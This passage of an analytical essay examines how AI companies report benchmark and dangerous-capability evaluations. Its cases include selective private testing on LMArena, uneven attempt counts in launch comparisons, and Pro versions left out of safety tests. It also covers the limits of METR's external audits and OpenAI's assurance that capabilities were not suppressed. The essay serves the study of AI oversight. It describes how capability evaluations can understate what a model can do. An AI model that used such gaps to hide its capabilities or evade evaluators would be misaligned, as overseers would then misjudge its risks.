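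The bias may take a while to disappear, though. If the original 3,000 votes still count and make the score 11 points too high, another 2,000 unbiased votes would reduce the error only to about 7 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 30,000 unbiased votes. Companies announce their scores at launch, when the bias is largest. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 votes from after release, but only if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel.

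In an earlier reply, LMArena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that a company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

Private tests also give a company data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena itself.

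Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena defends large-scale private testing and does not deny it, so the evidence that it happened is still strong. There is much weaker evidence for how many points companies gained from it.

### Unequal comparisons at launch

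When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) discloses that this used the company's "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". In this method, a model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The launch comparison set this score beside a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores under both methods:

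| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

With one attempt each, o3-mini did better than both Grok models, but o3-mini came last when the Grok models had 64 attempts and it had one.

Taking the most common of 64 answers is fairer than pass@64, which counts a question as solved even if 63 of the answers are wrong. The method helps when a model's errors are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always be the most common, but if it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will usually be chosen instead. Anyone can use the method without knowing the right answer, but they have to run the model 64 times.

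Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the comparison by saying that xAI had copied OpenAI's approach. But Data Phoenix notes that OpenAI had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with only one. This made OpenAI's claim about o3-mini more convincing, whereas xAI gave the advantage to its own new model. xAI also published its single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could correct the comparison. Even a comparison of one attempt each may not be equal, because one model may use far more tokens per attempt.

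Such comparisons were common before reasoning models. Chan described one in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* in July 2024. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when asked to reason step by step, but compared it with models that had answered directly. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's prompting method in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had worked without it.

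The choice of competitor also affects how good a model looks. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. But he thought Opus was slightly better in use, and he warned that exaggerated claims may not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well another company's model performs.

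A sound change of method can also happen to favour a new model. OpenAI began adjusting its HealthBench scores for length in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), because long answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 2.99 points. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so its score fell from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313, so its score fell only from 58.4 to 56.5. The adjustment turned GPT-5.1's 5.8-point lead into a 5.6-point lead for GPT-5.5.

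OpenAI had a good reason for the adjustment, which lowered the new model's score. It also published the unadjusted figures, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on the penalty and decide whether they agree with it.

### Headline settings and danger settings

A clear sign of bias would be a system card in which the same model gets more attempts or compute on advertised benchmarks than on tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest cases involve OpenAI's Pro versions, which use the same model as the ordinary version but run more compute in parallel. Companies sell this extra compute as a premium product. According to Scientific American, xAI charged $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 for a package that included a multi-agent version.

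OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together in March 2026. The launch announcement included benchmark scores for Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a colleague. Pro's advertised scores included 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and 58.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

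| | Advertised benchmarks | Published danger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Compute | Parallel compute added | No results for the Pro setting |

Mahajan and his colleague first presented Pro as an untested model. They later added that it was probably a scaffold around Thinking, and that others had noticed the same gap in the documentation of earlier Pro versions. They still argue that safety tests should cover the best available system, because extra compute can make a system significantly more capable at dangerous tasks.

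OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that results for the ordinary version are "strong proxies" for Pro, so it did not rerun its safety evaluations with parallel compute. One commenter on the forum post suggested a rationale, that tests of the underlying model should already allow for anything an attacker could build around it. An attacker could run the ordinary version many times and have a model pick the best answer, so a danger test with enough attempts would also cover Pro.

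This argument depends on how many attempts the danger tests allow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' disclosures, lists danger tests that used 12 attempts at capture-the-flag challenges, five attempts at long-form virology questions, and the most common of 32 answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Those tests were more generous than a launch benchmark that allows one attempt. However, tests of self-improvement often allowed only one, and the comparison records no danger tests for several companies.

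For GPT-5, OpenAI also made an exception to its rule and tested the Pro version on biology, because extra compute could raise the scores and the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. For GPT-5.5, it similarly tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz judged this release safe by a sufficient margin, but he was not confident that the tests would have detected new dangerous capabilities, and he relied partly on people's reactions to the model.

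None of these releases is a clear case of bias. GPT-5.4 comes closest, because OpenAI advertised one setting and published safety results for another. But the tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking for dangerous capabilities could have used enough repeated attempts to make up for the difference. To rule that out, readers would need the number of attempts and the token budget for both the advertised results and the safety results. The difference in settings also matters less when a company already treats a model as High, because a higher score would then change the classification only if it reached Critical.

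Even a clear difference in settings would have more than one explanation. A company may give more staff and compute to the benchmarks it advertises because those benchmarks help it earn money, without wanting low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Emails or testimony about why the company chose the settings would be better evidence of intent than the settings themselves.

A statistical choice can also make a measured risk look smaller. Chan describes an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. The study divided the work into five stages, such as obtaining materials and growing the agent. Experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it at all five stages, and students with GPT-4 did better at three. OpenAI corrected for testing five hypotheses and reported no statistically significant effect.

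Researchers usually make this correction to avoid false alarms. If each of five independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. The correction lowers that chance by requiring stronger evidence from each test, typically by cutting its allowed chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1%. Chan argues that OpenAI was asking a single question, whether GPT-4 helped with the whole task, and that the combined result was statistically significant.

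The combined test seems better suited to the question, and missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. But an analyst who combines the stages after seeing that all five point the same way can overstate the evidence. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming one main outcome before the study began. The correction it used is standard, so using it does not show that the company wanted a particular answer.

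### Verdicts that went against the company's interest

If developers consistently tried to keep danger scores low, they would be unlikely to declare that a threshold had been reached before the evidence required it. OpenAI has made such early declarations, for example when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and paused some of its internal work. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than the announcement, because it delayed some of the company's own work, while the announcement also advertised a powerful model.

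These decisions count against the idea that companies always suppress findings of danger. They are weaker evidence of how hard companies look for dangers. A company can respond cautiously to a high score and still get low scores elsewhere because it tested in a hurry. The cautious decisions also concern models that did well on the company's own tests, so they can't show how many other models would have crossed a threshold with better elicitation.

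### Who chooses the budget and the scaffold

Outside testers can check whether a company's settings were adequate if they can choose their own. METR did so with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used its own scaffold and allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, although the model improved only modestly beyond 5 million. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which did worse on these tasks. METR estimated that it would give a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for METR's own scaffold, though it could not run the two on exactly the same set of tasks.

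METR still had to rely on assurances from OpenAI that it could not check. OpenAI said that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR assumed for its assessment that both statements were true. If OpenAI had overlooked a better technique, or if one of its teams had failed to mention one, METR might not have discovered this with the scaffold and budget it chose.

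Under the nondisclosure agreement, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. It could publish anything based only on access that had since become public. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR repeated the warning in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same terms.

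Better reporting would help readers see such limits. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report describe who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had (including compute, time and money), how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. An audit card for the Codex-Max evaluation, for example, would give the token budget and the two-week schedule.

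Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.15 for describing the test procedure but only 0.35 for access and resources, where thirteen scored 0 and none scored 2. The average for how auditors were chosen and paid was 0.15. Only three reports, all from developers, included any information on this, and none of the reports by METR, AISI or Apollo Research did.

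These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the work, and the reports are now at least a year and a half old. An audit card also gives the auditor no new powers. The auditor can use it to disclose that a company imposed a small token budget, but not to raise the budget.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, might have more influence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a company's teams at work and would depend less on written assurances about which techniques those teams know. But the listed subjects of OpenAI's first embedded assessments did not include capability tests. To check elicitation, evaluators would need permission to rerun danger tests with the scaffold and compute used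 for the launch benchmarks, and to publish the result if it was higher.

Audit laws, such as the one in Illinois, raise the same issue. An auditor who only has to confirm that a company followed its own safety framework can do much of the work by reading documents. OpenAI's framework specifies no token budget, so a company with similar rules could pass such an audit after testing with a budget far below what an attacker could afford. A law would improve capability estimates more if it let the auditor choose the scaffold and budget for at least some tests. It would also have to specify who pays, because an auditor with little money might have to accept the company's own results.
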